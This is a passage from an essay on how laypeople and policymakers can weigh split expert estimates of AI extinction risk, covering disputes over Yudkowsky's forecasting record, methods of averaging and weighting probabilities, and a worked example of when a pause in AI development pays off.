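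Garfinkel kept the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He wrote that the nanotechnology forecast was more than a foolish teenage essay, because Yudkowsky had organised years of his life around it and because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current predictions about AI. Garfinkel also maintained that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make a person the best judge of how likely it is. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have accepted it early by being more confident than the evidence justified.

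The exchange shows how much expertise it takes to judge a track record. Garfinkel and his critics argued at length about points such as which of Yudkowsky's statements counted as predictions and whether each was unreasonable given what people knew at the time. A layperson would also have had to choose between them. Philosophers have similarly objected to Goldman's list as a whole, on the grounds that using the criteria well requires some of the knowledge a layperson lacks.

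### When the experts split

The commentator Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with the estimates of extinction risk. He thinks that people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but AI researchers don't have one. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. (His essay also carries an advertisement from its sponsor, an AI company called Mechanize, and asks applicants to name him as a reference.)

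Averaging experts' estimates is less neutral than it looks, because there is more than one way to do it, and the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of experts. If one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 40%, the ordinary average is about 20%. The geometric average, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 2%. The higher estimate dominates the ordinary average, while the geometric average gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight whether it is between 0.1% and 1% or between 4% and 40%.

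Weighting the experts raises the question of where the weights come from. Scores on test questions are one possible source, though nobody knows how well they carry over to AI risk. The critic who called a mixed record the price of entry suggested correcting for a known bias instead. He imagined a research project whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's confidence to 45%, give that figure 30% of the weight, and get

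0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is only about twice what the funder would get by ignoring Yudkowsky, and the critic thought a factor of two rarely matters to a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Another researcher replied that for some decisions the differences are enormous. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause human extinction helps only in the one future in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone. At 95%, it helps in one future in 20, and at 50%, in one in two. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention therefore needs to know whether to take the most extreme numbers literally.

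The critic later proposed dividing money and effort between the competing views, rather than merging them into one probability. Each view's supporters would have the most say over the decisions that matter most to them. Yudkowsky's followers, for example, might get some influence over how young safety researchers are trained, but couldn't cancel all work on pandemics. This avoids betting everything on one expert. The weights still matter, though, because raising a view's share of the budget from 10% to 20% doubles what its supporters can spend.

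Outsiders can also assess the arguments themselves. The same critic thought that experts are most useful for showing which ideas deserve attention, and that their exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that people do, and should, both weigh arguments and defer to experts. If he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he would neither spend them trying to learn the chemistry nor ignore the people who already know it.

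For some policies, an outsider doesn't need to decide which expert's estimate is right. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because either is high enough that governments should try to reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. This holds for measures with few downsides, such as safety tests, but not for those with serious downsides. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk, but would do as much harm, through delayed medicines and lost growth, as a 2% chance of extinction. The pause is then worth it only if the risk is above 4%, so someone who thinks the risk is 17% should support it and someone who thinks it is 2% should not.

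Another reader pointed out that forecasters who give low risk estimates may already expect governments to regulate AI. If a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and thinks regulation is 90% likely, the forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Citing that number as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake, because the same forecaster puts the risk without regulation at 20%.

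A minister deciding on the pause therefore only needs to know whether the risk without a pause is above or below 4%, and she can put that question to researchers on both sides. At least a quarter of those in the 2024 survey gave a figure below 4%. She could ask them what they expect to keep the risk that low, and whether they are counting on governments to act.
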